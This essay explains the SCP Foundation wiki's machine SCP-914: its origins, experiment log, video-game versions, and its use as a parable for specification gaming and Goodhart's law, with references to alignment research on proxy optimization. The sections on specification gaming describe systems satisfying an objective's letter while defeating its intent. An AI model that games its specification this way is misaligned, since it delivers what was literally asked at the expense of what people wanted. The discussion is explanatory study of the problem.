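# SCP-914 "The Clockworks" as a parable of literal-minded optimization

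## The article, the machine and the people who write its tests

SCP-914, nicknamed "The Clockworks", is a fictional machine from an early article on the SCP Foundation wiki, a website where volunteers write fiction together. It is a room-sized mass of gears with two booths and a dial with five settings: Rough, Coarse, 1:1, Fine and Very Fine. Someone puts an object into one booth, picks a setting and winds a key, and some minutes later a changed object appears in the other booth. The article uses the word "refine" for this change but doesn't define it. The new object is often an improvement in some sense, but often it is also useless or kills somebody.

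A reader can informally take the machine as a parable about instructions carried out in a way nobody wanted, which is a real problem in artificial intelligence. Dr Gears, the pseudonymous user who wrote the article, says it came from a love of clockwork and steampunk and doesn't mention AI.

### A wiki of mock reports

The name "SCP Foundation" refers to both the wiki and the fictional secret organization whose files it presents. The organization tracks down, locks up and studies objects, creatures and places that break the laws of nature, and hides them from the public. "SCP" stands for its motto, "Secure, Contain, Protect", and for "special containment procedures", the part of each file that explains how to keep the thing locked up. *The Unsung Muse of Speculative Fiction Is a Wikipedia Community* (Tor.com, 2020) gives a cordless phone as a typical example, a banal object described in the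 flat language of a research report. By July 2026 the wiki had articles on more than 10,400 numbered objects.

The files start with a number and an object class, followed by the containment procedures and then a description. The description uses what an essay hosted by NC State University calls "dispassionate, vaguely scientific language". Many end with addenda, which may include interviews or records of experiments.

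The object class grades how hard a thing is to contain, not how much harm it can do. "Keter" objects are close to impossible to contain and would threaten all of humanity if they got loose. "Safe" means that the staff know how to contain the object. SCP-914 is Safe, although one test in its original write-up leaves eight guards and two researchers dead.

The machine's records constantly use two more conventions. Black bars and the words "[DATA EXPUNGED]" mark places where a censor has supposedly removed a name or a secret, which also lets a writer leave the worst part to the reader's imagination. "D-class personnel" are expendable human test subjects, usually convicts, who are identified by numbers instead of names and used in experiments too dangerous for the Foundation's own employees. "Terminated" means that the guards killed the subject.

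### The machine and the rules for its use

Diffchecker's *SCP-914 on EditThis*, a text-comparison page, preserves two early versions of the article side by side. In both, the machine weighs several tons and covers eighteen square meters. It has over eight million moving parts, including screw drives, belts, pulleys, gears and springs, made mostly of tin and copper with some wood and cloth. The Foundation's researchers have found no electronics and no power source except a mainspring. Copper tubes connect the main body to two booths, each ten feet by seven by seven, labeled "Intake" and "Output". A copper panel between the booths has a large knob with a small arrow that points to one of the five settings. The key that winds the mainspring is below the knob.

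The operator places an object in the Intake booth, a door slides shut and a small bell sounds. The operator then turns the knob to a setting and winds the key. The machine works for five to ten minutes, depending on the size of the object, and the result appears in the Output booth. Nobody has ever seen an object inside the machine during a run, and close study has not shown how the machine produces the result.

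Later contributors had their characters try to find out. In the experiment log on the SCP Wiki, one researcher sends in a working camera. After 17 seconds it transmits a view of gears and goes dead. When the picture returns, shortly before the Output door opens, it comes from a different camera. In another entry the staff remove a single gear, and the key turns without catching. They fit a brass copy and the machine runs again, after a pause of 3.5 seconds. The Foundation can repair at least some of the machine without understanding any of it.

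The rules are strict on paper. Staff must submit a formal request and get approval from site command before operating the machine, which is kept in research cell 109-B with two guards on duty at all times. At least one guard must accompany any researcher throughout a test. The guards have a full list of approved tests, and if a researcher runs a test that isn't on it, they stop the session and remove everyone from the cell, and formal discipline follows. The rules also include a warning against using the Rough setting on explosives.

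The same warning forbids any testing of biological matter and refers the reader to "document 109-B:117", which records two tests on D-class men. The second man went through the machine on the Very Fine setting, and his escape caused the ten deaths already mentioned. The Foundation then discontinued biological testing. According to the separate log, however, a researcher may test living things with clearance from "O5 Command", the Foundation's ruling council.

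Most of this wording has lasted. SCP - Containment Breach Wiki's *SCP-914*, a fan page about a video game, copies a later version of the description, which matches the early text almost word for word apart from small corrections and metric booth sizes (3 by 2.1 by 2.1 meters).

### One afternoon in 2008

The Foundation began on June 22, 2007, when an anonymous user of the imageboard 4chan posted a mock report on SCP-173, a concrete statue that kills people when nobody is looking at it. Other users wrote more reports in the same style. Threads on 4chan disappear after a while, so on January 19, 2008, someone set up a wiki for the series on EditThis, a free hosting service. SCP Wiki's *History Of The Universe* describes a site with no administrators and no process for deleting bad articles, where anyone could edit any entry. When EditThis began to demand payment, a user moved the project to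 another host, Wikidot, and the present site opened to the public on July 25, 2008.

SCP-914 dates from the site's months on EditThis. In *Interviewing Icons*, WhiteGuard (2021) interviewed Dr Gears for the site's thirteenth anniversary and asked for the story behind the article. Gears said the idea came to him whole, unlike the ideas for much of his other work. He put the article together "in basically a single afternoon" and posted it without expecting much.

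SCP-914 has to be dated from the events around it because, according to TV Tropes, the original upload dates of several early articles were lost in the 2008 move from EditThis to Wikidot. The wiki's own history lists Dr Gears among the writers who arrived in January 2008. But LeJeune (2025), in *This Is Considered Normal*, an opinionated fan history that draws on archived threads, says he first posted on 4chan that April, under the name "Cog", with a batch of ten objects that did not include SCP-914. LeJeune also reports that volunteers finished copying the EditThis articles to Wikidot on July 26, 2008, though a few people kept using the old wiki until the host deleted it on September 6. SCP-914 was therefore written by September 6 at the latest, and probably by July 26.

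We can therefore be confident that the article existed by the summer of 2008, and the best guess is that it was written that spring or early summer. The first addendum is dated "5/14". If Dr Gears simply used the day on which he was writing, that would be May 14, 2008, which fits this estimate. But the date is part of the story and has no year.

The two EditThis versions also show how the text changed in its first months. The older one has ten tests and misspells a setting as "Corse". The newer one corrects the spelling and adds two tests, a cellphone and a revolver. Dr Gears told WhiteGuard that the original tests contain a joke in which the researchers start feeding in whatever they have lying around, until one of them puts in a colleague's belongings and the colleague retaliates. The older version has only one personal item, a wristwatch, which comes out in pieces. The cellphone, with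 a different owner's name blacked out, may be the retaliation, in which case the older version had only half the joke. Anyone could edit the wiki, so someone other than Dr Gears may have added the cellphone.

The new site had over 33,000 visits in its first five days, according to LeJeune, but in early August 2008 it had only 35 registered users, and its top-rated article had five positive votes. When WhiteGuard's interview appeared in July 2021, SCP-914 had a rating of +2,436.

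### The experiment log

Readers wanted more than the twelve tests. The machine is easy to write about because any object can be the input, so the writer only has to think of the output. Dr. Gears started a separate page for further tests, with a fixed form that records the researcher's name, the date, the total number of items, and then an input, a setting and an output for each run. Researchers may add a note at the end, and many of the jokes are in these notes. Gears wrote the first numbered entries himself, beginning with four pocket watches. Many others signed later entries, including Dr. Grangan, Dr. Ouros, Professor "Q", Dr. Hadian and the occasional intern.

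The entry numbers and dates give a rough idea of how fast the log grew. The numbering starts at 0101, and the first legible date is August 15, 2009. Entry 0199 is dated April 29, 2018, and entry 1200, on a continuation page of the SCP Wiki, is dated November 5, 2019. The log therefore gained about a thousand tests in eighteen months, compared with about a hundred in the nine years before. The dates are part of the fiction, though contributors seem to have used the real calendar. Moderators also remove weak entries, which may have thinned out the early years.

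WhiteGuard counted more than 1,800 experiments in the log in July 2021 and called it the largest on the site. Dr Gears calls it "basically a mini-wiki". SCP Wiki's *SCP-914 Experiment Log Guidelines* gives the same figure, "1800+ tests", without a date. Both figures count entries, and one entry often takes the same kind of object through several settings, so the number of separate runs is much larger.

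Contributors add proposed tests to a sandbox page, and a moderator moves each one into the log, asks for changes or rejects it. The moderator who wrote the guidelines credits this quality control with much of the log's growth. He also appears in the fiction as "Dr. Veritas", a senior figure who scolds researchers in the notes for breaking the rules, so some of the Foundation's discipline is ordinary wiki moderation written into the story. The log records what many different writers found funny or frightening and a few moderators accepted, and nobody worked out the machine's behavior in advance.

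### The machine in games

Many people know SCP-914 without having read the log, because they have used the machine in *SCP – Containment Breach*, a horror game based on the wiki. The game's launch in 2012 brought the wiki a surge of new members. WhiteGuard thought the game had likely helped SCP-914's exposure, and Dr Gears compared seeing the machine there to seeing his child on television. The game's share of SCP-914's fame is impossible to measure. Dr Gears's three highest-rated pages in 2021 were SCP-682, SCP-106 and SCP-914, and all three appear in the game, but a developer would naturally pick articles that readers already liked.

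The game had to make an unpredictable machine usable for players, and the SCP - Containment Breach Wiki lists the results. The Rough and Coarse settings destroy an item or take it apart. 1:1 swaps it for something equivalent, and Fine generally gives a better version. A keycard on Fine usually comes back one security level higher, although a level 3 card is very likely to turn into a playing card.

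The Very Fine setting is risky. It turns a ballistic vest into one too bulky for the player to pick up. It makes eyedrops so strong that the player no longer blinks, which would help against SCP-173, since it attacks whenever nobody is watching it, but the drops also badly blur the player's sight. A player caught in the booth on Fine or Very Fine moves faster for a while and then dies. Players can also use the machine to upgrade or downgrade items in a second game, *SCP: Secret Laboratory*, according to SCP Secret Laboratory's *SCP-914*.

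### Specification gaming

The vest and the eyedrops have a counterpart outside fiction. AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The specification is what someone wrote down or said, such as an instruction, a rule or a formula for awarding points. The intended outcome is what that person hoped to get by it. Specification gaming can happen even when the specification looked sensible to the person who wrote it.

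King Midas is the familiar example. In the Greek myth, the god Dionysus offers him a wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His bread and wine turn to gold too, and he has to beg the god to take the gift back before he starves. Dionysus gave him exactly what he had asked for. Midas wanted to be rich and stay alive, but he mentioned only the riches, presumably because staying alive seemed too obvious to mention.

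Midas could state his wish in a full sentence, but the operator of SCP-914 can only put an object in the booth and choose one of five labeled settings on a dial.

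## What "refine" turns out to mean in the tests

A reader can only work out what "refine" means by comparing the objects that went in with the objects that came out.

### Steel, mice and two men

The first test object in the early versions on Diffchecker is a kilogram of steel. On Rough it becomes a pile of chunks that look laser-cut. On 1:1 it becomes a kilogram of steel screws, and a second run on 1:1 gives a kilogram of carpet tacks. On Very Fine, an operator who needed steel loses all of it. The kilogram turns into several gases, which drift away, and one gram of an unknown metal that withstands 50,000 degrees, conducts electricity almost perfectly and doesn't bend or break under any force.

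A reader might guess from these runs that Rough breaks a thing up, 1:1 exchanges it for something equivalent and Very Fine improves it a great deal. Fine is harder to interpret because the early versions use it only once, on a chimpanzee, and give the output as "[DATA EXPUNGED]". In a later copy of the article on Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction, the carpet tacks come from Fine instead of 1:1. This change gives Fine a visible result, but it also makes the tacks an improvement on the steel rather than its equivalent.

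Tests on living things make the 1:1 setting look less harmless. A white mouse becomes a brown mouse, which seems a fair exchange. Subject D-186, a white man of 42 who is 185 cm tall and weighs 108 kg, comes out as a Hispanic man of the same age, 8 kg lighter and 3 cm taller. He is confused and agitated and attacks the guards, who kill him. Nobody establishes whether he is still D-186 in a different body or somebody else. If "1:1" can mean exchanging one mouse for another, it can also mean exchanging one man for another, without preserving who he is.

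The deadly escape of Subject D-187, a 28-year-old man refined on Very Fine, ended biological testing. The description of what he became is redacted, but the creature also broke open three other containment areas, and members of the team that stopped it lost part of their memories. It died some hours later by dissolving into blue ash, which blinded the researchers nearby. D-187 had presumably become stronger and harder to kill, which is one kind of improvement.

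An instruction is underspecified when several outcomes would satisfy it but only some are wanted. Even 1:1, which looks like the most exact label on the dial, is underspecified. In test 0150 of the experiment log on the SCP Wiki, a researcher sends in a £10 note on 1:1 in three successive weeks. The first comes back as 100 Hong Kong dollars, the second as two £5 notes and the third as €11.60. All three are worth about ten pounds, but somebody who wanted change for a shop in London could use only the second.

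### The two meanings of "fine"

The clearest case of an underspecified instruction is test 0102, in which the character Dr. Gears refines three copies of the Foundation's files on SCP-914. On the 1:1 setting, he gets a folder with the same documents in chronological order.

On Fine he gets a bound book of 400 pages that look solid black. Under a microscope, each page holds about twenty thousand characters in an unknown script. That makes about eight million characters in all, roughly as many as the machine has moving parts, though that may be a coincidence. Each sentence is scattered over many pages and needs its own complicated formula to decode. After 225 hours of work, the staff have partly translated two sentences, and they think the book records the machine's internal structure, information the Foundation badly wants.

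On the Very Fine setting, the files become a single sheet of paper that weighs as much as the whole stack. Turning it over to the right shows the next page, and turning it to the left shows the previous one. The sheet adds no information, and it is much easier to store than the files but slower to browse.

In a note under the test, Dr. Gears suggests that the machine can refine a thing in two directions. It can make the thing more complex, with more connections between its parts or more meaning for people, or it can simplify the thing by separating it into its materials, with a loss of meaning. The word is also ambiguous in ordinary English, since people refine a plan by adding detail and refine crude oil by separating it and removing parts of it. The black book is a more complex version of the files, and the single sheet is at least a more compact one. A researcher who wanted to learn about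 the machine would prefer the book, and one who wanted to save space would prefer the sheet, but the dial doesn't let them choose.

Some outputs better fit other senses of "Fine", such as "beautifully made". In test 0119, another researcher runs a set of research notes on SCP-914 through the machine on Fine and gets a leather-bound volume of 256 vellum pages, written in calligraphy with gold and silver leaf. The text is an exact translation of the notes into an old dialect of Finnish.

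"Fine" can also mean "ground very small". Two sets of magnetic toys, in tests 0156 and 1202, come out as powder on Very Fine. Test 1503, on a later page of the SCP Wiki, describes another universe's version of the machine, which has extra settings. On Coarse, it turns an iron cube into dust with grains a millimeter across. On "Obliterate", at the destructive end of the dial, the dust is a thousand times finer and shoots out of the booth at more than three times the speed of sound. The researcher in charge concludes that turning the dial further gives more complex objects, which supports Dr. Gears's first meaning. But if "fine" referred to grain size, Obliterate would be the finest setting.

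### Stress balls, songs and a cheeseburger

In some tests the trouble comes from the object's name. In test 0134 Dr. Hadian brings three homemade stress balls, rice-filled balloons that people squeeze to relax. On 1:1, one becomes a small juggling bean bag. On Fine, he gets a stress ball that hurls itself at the nearest person's face every one to five minutes, or at the stomach or crotch if the face is covered. Hadian guesses in his note that the machine "took the idea of a 'stress' ball very literally."

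A literal reading follows the words of an instruction or label without considering what the person meant by them. A "stress ball" could relieve stress or cause it, and only people who already know the product can tell which. The third ball, on Very Fine, becomes a palm-sized living teddy bear that likes to nuzzle ankles and asks for affection. Some people would find that relaxing, so the two settings seem to have produced opposite readings of the same label.

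Song titles cause a similar problem. In test 0160 a researcher refines a CD of Jack Johnson's "Banana Pancakes" on Very Fine, and the listeners taste maple syrup and feel full for hours. The next day he tries Britney Spears's "Toxic". On Very Fine the song makes its listeners ecstatic and puts an unknown poison in their blood. One of them dies. A colleague advises against refining more CDs with titles that could sound dangerous.

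Test 0116 uses a written request. A researcher writes out an order for a Quarter Pounder with cheese, without pickles or onions, plus large fries and a medium Pepsi, and refines a copy on each of three settings:

| Setting | Output |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | An order for a Whopper, onion rings and a Coke |
| Fine | Counterfeit dollars, made of paper and pencil lead, for the exact price of the meal plus tax |
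| Very Fine | Unknown symbols that give anyone who looks at them a sudden craving for a cheeseburger |

The researcher doesn't get a burger from any of them. The money would be a sensible answer if a shop would take it, but it is plainly fake. The symbols fit the opening words of the order, "I would like", because they make other people want a burger too.

The researcher placed a sheet of paper in the booth and turned the knob, which is a request to refine the paper rather than an order in the usual sense. All three outputs are refined sheets of paper by some standard, so the machine did not necessarily misunderstand him. It may also have had nothing to make a burger from. Under the moderator's guidelines for SCP Wiki contributors, the machine neither creates nor destroys matter and has to build with what it receives. Many entries break this rule, but the dollars made of paper and pencil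 lead follow it closely.

### The cross, the ring and the swastika

Other outputs depend on what an object means to people, even when examining the object wouldn't reveal that meaning. In test 0105, Dr. Cenh refines two identical wooden cross pendants. On Rough, one becomes a piece of wood with three flat sides, possibly a fragment of a larger cross. On Fine, the other becomes a crucifix with a detailed carving of Christ. As a shape, a cross is only two bars of wood, which a carver could have improved with better wood or a smoother finish. Dr. Cenh suggests that the machine may understand religion.

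One cross is weak evidence for that. Test 0142 comes much closer to a proper experiment. A D-class prisoner owns a silver ring that, by her account, has been in her family "for generations", and Dr. Geralds obtains two more identical rings. He refines one of the new rings on Fine and gets a silver pendant. The other, on Very Fine, becomes a bracelet that makes its wearer feel more confident and attractive. He then refines the family ring on Very Fine and gets a ring engraved in loving memory of a named person, who the staff confirm was a dead relative of the prisoner.

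The last two runs used the same setting and the same kind of ring, and differed only in the ring's history. The machine's outputs vary a great deal, so with a single run of each, the difference between a bracelet and a ring could be chance. The name is harder to attribute to chance, since it wasn't written anywhere on the original ring. Dr. Geralds concludes that the machine acts on the meaning people give to objects, though he feels he is still missing something. The new ring is a memorial that would probably have meant a lot to the prisoner, but she has lost her heirloom and the Foundation keeps the new ring in storage, where it is of no use to anyone.

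Geralds's conclusion also draws on a test he ran the same day with four printed swastikas. The symbol is sacred in Hinduism and was also the Nazi emblem. Two runs on 1:1 produced a photograph of Adolf Hitler and a picture of a lotus, a common Hindu symbol. Two on Fine produced a painted portrait of Hitler and a detailed image of the Hindu goddess Lakshmi. The operator had no control over which of the symbol's meanings shaped the result.

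### A ball that bounces too well

In test 0118, Dr. Syka Brown refines a toy ball three times, putting each output back into the machine. The ball's cardboard label reads "Bouncy Ball". On Fine it becomes an "Extra Bouncy Ball" that behaves just like one from a shop. On Fine again it becomes a smaller "Super-Duper Bouncy Ball", which its supposed manufacturer doesn't seem to make and which loses less than 1% of its energy at each bounce. On Very Fine the ball's appearance doesn't change, but when Dr. Brown drops it, it causes forty-five casualties, reaches escape velocity and leaves the Earth. The Foundation believes it is now orbiting Mars.

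A short calculation, which doesn't come from the log, illustrates how quickly such a ball's bounces could grow. Suppose someone drops a ball from 1 m, there is no air resistance, and each bounce multiplies the ball's energy by a fixed factor *r*. The height it reaches is proportional to its energy, so after *n* bounces it rises to *rⁿ* meters.

| Energy after each bounce | Height on the 10th bounce | Height on the 50th bounce |
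|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 m | almost nothing |
| 99% | 0.90 m | 0.61 m |
| 110% | 2.6 m | 117 m |

No real ball can gain energy by bouncing. A ball that gained 10% more energy with each bounce would leave the floor at about 170 km/h on its fiftieth bounce, and on its 165th it would be fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity.

Bounciness is a proxy here, a measurable property that stands in for what someone wants. A child wants a ball that is fun to play with. Fun is hard to measure, but the share of energy a ball keeps with each bounce is easy, and among the balls in a shop a higher share usually makes a better toy. That stops being true above 100%, where each bounce is higher than the one before and the ball never stops. Nobody could have learned this from shop balls, because they all lose energy with each bounce and come to rest.

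This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once it is optimized hard. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general problem as using a helpful metric so much that further optimization is ineffective or harmful.

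*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In "regressional" Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are only partly correlated from the start, so a basketball team that picks its players by height alone will often choose badly. In "extremal" Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which it was correlated with the goal. The ball is an example of the extremal kind, which is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply at some point.

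In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the real goal and "strong" when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores tend to come from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and further optimization can do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same distinction using the correlation between measure and goal under heavy optimization, which fades to zero in the weak case and turns negative in the strong one.

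Test 0146 is a good example of the weak form. A researcher refines a DVD of *The Matrix* on Fine three times in a row. The first output is a DVD that resists damage. The second is a Blu-ray disc with twenty thousand times more bonus material than the retail disc. The third holds far more still, but the Foundation needs eight months to build a device that can read it. Someone who wanted to watch the film with a few extras would have been better off stopping after the first or second run.

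Stopping early can also be the right policy in theory. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that pursues a proxy for what its designer wants. In their model, "optimization pressure" is a number that controls how far the agent may move from a harmless starting behavior to raise its proxy score. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with no limit on this pressure produces a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractical amount of information about what they want. But even with very little information, some proxy combined with limited pressure gives a better result than the starting behavior. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The Super-Duper Bouncy Ball, an excellent toy one step before the disaster, would be the result of limited pressure.

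The comparison depends on some guesswork. The third run used a different setting from the first two, so Dr. Brown didn't just repeat the same step too many times. The censor has also blacked out which property changed. The labels and the ending strongly suggest it was bounciness, but nobody in the entry confirms it.

### Watches, a painting and a violin

The same request can produce very different results, which suggests that the machine doesn't always follow a request's literal meaning. Midas's wish, by contrast, turned everything he touched to gold. In test 0101, Dr. Gears puts in four gold-plated pocket watches, one after another, all on Fine. He gets a clockwork bird that calls like a robin, a toy train engine, a working miniature grandfather clock, and a small metal sculpture of a piano. Only the clock still tells the time. Dr. Gears notes a high level of randomness and adds that the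 machine tends to keep something of the original, in this case clockwork. The piano may be an exception, since nothing in the entry suggests that it has moving parts.

Later researchers come to expect this variety. In test 1209, recorded on another page of the SCP Wiki, two calculators processed on the Fine setting both turn into abacuses. The researcher finds the repetition so unusual that he decides to treat both abacuses as anomalous until he knows more.

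Randomness is a serious problem for the parable. When the stress ball attacks people, the word "stress" seems to explain why, but a reader who looks for such explanations can find them for many different outputs. If the watch had only ever become a bird, someone might have said that the machine took the word "watch" literally and made something to look at. The other three results show that this explanation would be weak. The literal reading is more convincing for "Toxic", where the output matches a specific and unlikely detail of the input, than for objects that could have become almost anything.

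Very Fine also sometimes gives people just what they would want. In test 0110, Dr. Clopine refines five prints of the *Mona Lisa* from an ordinary office printer. On 1:1, one becomes a print of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*. On Fine, another becomes an oil painting on canvas, in modern paint. On Very Fine, another becomes a small *Mona Lisa* in oil on a poplar panel, the same wood as the original, with apparently hand-ground pigments. Tests date it to the early sixteenth century. It isn't dangerous, and Dr. Clopine hangs it in the office.

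A violin does even better in test 0128. On Fine, it is in perfect tune and stays that way even if someone tampers with it. On Very Fine, it also lets anyone play any song perfectly, with a tone that normally takes years of practice, and the music calms people who hear it. "Refine" here means what a musician would hope, though the machine apparently received no more instruction than Dr. Brown gave it for the ball.

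An operator still can't rely on such results. In test 0108 a researcher puts in a pound of raw ground beef on Very Fine and gets two well-done steaks with a little gravy. He then puts in another pound on the same setting. The description of what came out is redacted, but the thing was alive and the staff had to kill it.

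## Whether the machine pursues any objective

Midas got a bad result because Dionysus gave him exactly what he asked for. SCP-914 works as the same kind of parable only if the machine has an aim that differs from what the operator wanted. If it has no aim, the ball that bounced to Mars is only an accident, and readers can't learn anything from it about how people word their requests.

A machine can have an objective without having a mind. A chess program's objective is to win, in the sense that its moves lead toward checkmate from very different positions. A fair test of a supposed objective is whether knowing it helps predict what the machine will do next. The article's author and the moderator who maintains the log have suggested three accounts of what SCP-914 is doing.

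### Better by its own standard

The moderator writes in the SCP Wiki's contributor guidelines that the machine's "understanding of improvement is probably different from yours". In his model entry, a digital thermometer refined on Very Fine becomes an intricate instrument with several dials. The dials respond to direction as well as temperature, but they show symbols that match no known numbers. He calls this definitely an improvement, but useless because nobody can read it.

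He takes his other example from the video game, which he doesn't count as part of the story. On the Very Fine setting, the machine turns a level 4 security card into a "master" credit card with no number on it. A "master" card ought to outrank a level 4 card, so the result is arguably an improvement, but it is an obvious forgery that nobody could use.

These two examples imply different standards. The thermometer is better if an instrument improves by measuring more things, whether or not anyone can read it, while the card is better only because of a pun. The guidelines include a deliberately bad entry in which a 500-gigabyte hard drive becomes a two-terabyte drive of a faster type. This is an improvement by almost any standard, but the moderator rejects it as out of character because the machine "just obediently improved" the drive.

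Some results in the SCP Wiki's experiment log fit the idea of a private standard. In test 0136, an unsolved Sudoku comes back from Fine solved, with scribbles in the margins. Another, on Very Fine, becomes a richer puzzle that nobody knows how to solve, a huge grid containing Greek letters, arrows, Japanese characters and unknown pictographs. In test 0132, a copy of *The New York Times* comes back from Fine with its factual errors corrected and its clumsy sentences marked up as if in red pen, but the film critic's column now completely contradicts the original. An opinion about a film isn't a factual error, so either the machine has its own taste in films or it was doing something other than correcting mistakes.

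This account is weak because it can explain any result. If nobody knows the standard, every output might be an improvement by it, including all four of the unrelated objects that Dr. Gears got from his pocket watches. A more modest and slightly better version is that Fine and Very Fine usually add something, such as detail, information or a new ability, but an operator still can't use it to predict what the machine will add.

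### A machine with parts missing

Dr Gears suggests instead, in a comment that opens the guidelines, that the machine "might not actually be working right". The Foundation would then have only the core of a larger system, damaged by ages of neglect and wear. He compares it to a car engine, which can lose pieces and still turn over, though it no longer runs properly. A researcher in the log similarly writes, after the experiment with the missing gear, "maybe it's already broken".

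That experiment complicates the comparison with an engine, because losing one gear among millions of parts stopped the whole machine. The parts the machine lost long ago may have done other jobs. They might even have let an operator specify a request in more detail than the five labels allow, but that is a guess, and nobody in the log has found them.

The *Mona Lisa* on poplar was superb, whereas damage should also produce some shoddy work. If the machine is broken, the fault affects what it makes much more than the quality of the work.

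This account would change the parable a good deal. A broken machine can get even a clear instruction wrong, and the fault then lies in the machine rather than the instruction. Specification gaming requires a system that does what the specification says. "Refine" may have had an exact meaning for the people who built SCP-914, but a damaged machine's outputs would be poor evidence of that meaning.

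### Faces in clouds

Dr Gears has also suggested that the machine never had a serious purpose. When a reader asked long ago where it came from, he left the answer open but said he pictured the work of a mad genius, made as "a kind of toy for nobility". WhiteGuard asked him about the toy in 2021, and Gears replied that people attach their own values to things from the past and often get them wrong. They see a giant figure carved into a hillside and assume it had a grand meaning, when somebody may have carved it for fun. He said the Foundation does the same with SCP-914 and finds patterns "with no more substance than seeing faces in clouds or tree bark".

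Gears said he had tried to deal with the machine's origin in his story "Clockwork Time". Its point, he said, is that the researchers are trying to learn the secrets of the universe from a child's toy. The moderator ends the guidelines by quoting another comment, in which Gears warns that it is easy to see a personality or a will in any complex machine, "but that way lies disaster".

People who investigate a random process only when it seems to predict something will eventually find foresight in it, and the log has good examples. In test 0106, a hundred dollars processed on Fine becomes a shareholder's note of the same value in a company called Soap from Corpses Products, which is secretly a Foundation front. The shares later soar, and the Foundation investigates whether the machine had predicted the rise. In test 0133, a tarot card processed on Very Fine becomes a business card announcing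 that Dr. Hadian will win the lottery that night. He doesn't win, writes "Figures" in his note, and the matter ends there.

In test 0130, Technician Lantern refines quartz three times on Fine and gets a tuning fork that temporarily damages people's hearing, a swarm of crystal hornets that attacks him, and a floating ring that never stops ringing. A microphone then records someone, presumably Lantern, accusing the machine of trying to get him fired.

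The name on the family ring suggests that some patterns are less flimsy than these. But a pattern can be real without serving a purpose, just as an echo depends closely on what somebody shouts but has no aim. Dr. Geralds saw the ring as a response to human meaning "rather than any self-aware view" of objects.

A toy has a purpose of a kind, which is to amuse whoever plays with it. If SCP-914 is a toy, a surprising output is a success, and the researchers are disappointed because they expected a tool.

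### A game of chess and a direct question

Some characters suspect that the machine is conscious. After the files on SCP-914 came back as a single endless sheet of paper, a general wrote that he didn't care about the proof that the machine has no self-awareness, because "this thing is LAUGHING at us!" Nobody in the entry explains what the proof was.

The best evidence that the machine has a goal comes from test 0111. Professor "Q" puts in a chessboard set up for a new game, on the 1:1 setting, and it comes back with the white king's pawn two squares forward. He moves a black pawn and sends the board through again. It comes back with the white queen moved diagonally, another legal move. The professor writes that he knows the machine is probably not sentient, "but that hardly explains why it's winning".

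The log doesn't include the odds of making two legal moves by chance, but they are low. The board has 32 pieces and 32 empty squares, so there are 1,024 ways to shift one piece to an empty square. Only 20 of them are legal first moves for White, and about 30 are legal on the second turn. A machine that shifted one piece at random each time would make two legal moves in a row about once in 1,700 attempts. So the outputs very likely follow the rules of chess. But two moves are too few to show that the machine is trying to win, and bringing the queen out so early is usually a beginner's mistake. The only evidence that the professor is losing is his own statement.

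If the machine really did win game after game, "it tries to win" would be a useful prediction and therefore an objective in the sense used here. But that objective would be specific to chess and wouldn't help anyone predict what the machine would do to a stress ball.

In test 0131 Dr. Veritas asks outright. He writes "Are you sentient?" on five identical notes, and the entry gives results for four:

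| Setting | Output |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Ink and wood pulp |
| 1:1 | The same question in longer words and different handwriting |
| Fine | René Descartes's argument, in Latin, that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it |
| Very Fine | A passage by John Locke on the mind as a source of its own ideas |

The Fine result looks like a yes, since "I exist" is a good answer to the question, but we would also expect Descartes if the machine had turned a plain note about consciousness into a distinguished one, just as it turned an ordinary ring into a bracelet. Dr. Veritas could have separated the two explanations by sending in a note that asked whether his desk was sentient. If Descartes came back again, the first result would be no evidence either way about whether the machine is sentient. He records the test as "inconclusive".

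Other apparent signs of a mind come from the writers. In test 0124, a Samsung Galaxy Note 7, a phone notorious for catching fire, becomes a hand grenade on the 1:1 setting, and the researcher decides that the machine has a sense of humor and follows the news. The entry is dated October 2015, but the phone didn't go on sale until August 2016, so the joke came from a writer who already knew about the fires. Test 0117 is a clearer example, because the input is "My screw", the output is "Your screw", and the joke is entirely in the wording of the record.

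### What the moderators keep

The moderators who decide what goes into the log prefer surprising entries. The guidelines on the SCP Wiki include the line "For this log, predictable is boring" and recommend subverting the reader's expectations. A plain improvement can still be accepted if it is interesting in itself or if the last setting produces a surprise. In Test 1200, for example, on a continuation page of the SCP Wiki, copper wire becomes thinner wire that conducts better on Fine and a floating copper sphere on Very Fine. The intern who signs the entry has left out the Rough and Coarse results "for brevity".

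This is a selection effect, which means that the way somebody collected the examples has changed what they seem to show. Suppose the machine were real, and the moderators published every test that went wrong in an interesting way but only one in ten of those that went as expected. The log would then greatly exaggerate the problem:

| Tests that really go wrong | Published tests that go wrong |
|---|---|
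| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

A reader who knew the one-in-ten figure could work backward to the true rate, but SCP-914 has no true rate because nobody ever ran the machine. The contributors made up the outputs with the same taste for surprises, so the log can't show how often literal instructions go wrong.

The log isn't a reliable guide to how dangerous the machine's products are either, and here the selection of tests may understate the danger. The moderator discourages tests that kill large numbers of people because they make the Foundation's staff look like idiots. He is also tired of researchers storing their new weapons in the armory, since a rifle that seems safe might create a black hole on its 987th shot. Without his advice, the log would probably contain more disasters and fewer useless objects.

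Contributors break the rule about matter, although the guidelines call it the only real rule. It also forbids changes at the atomic level, so a silver spoon can't become gold-plated cutlery. Yet in the log on the SCP Wiki, a Bible acquires lead pages and a gold cover (test 0115), bronze plaques become CDs (0107) and a piece of paper becomes a cube of metal alloy (0120). In the original article, probably written long before the rule, Dr Gears turned steel into gases, and he requires the machine only to conserve mass. A lack of ingredients is therefore a weak explanation for why the machine gave fake money to the man who ordered a cheeseburger.

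The contributors and moderators aim to surprise the reader, and that objective predicts the contents of the log better than any of the three accounts of the machine.

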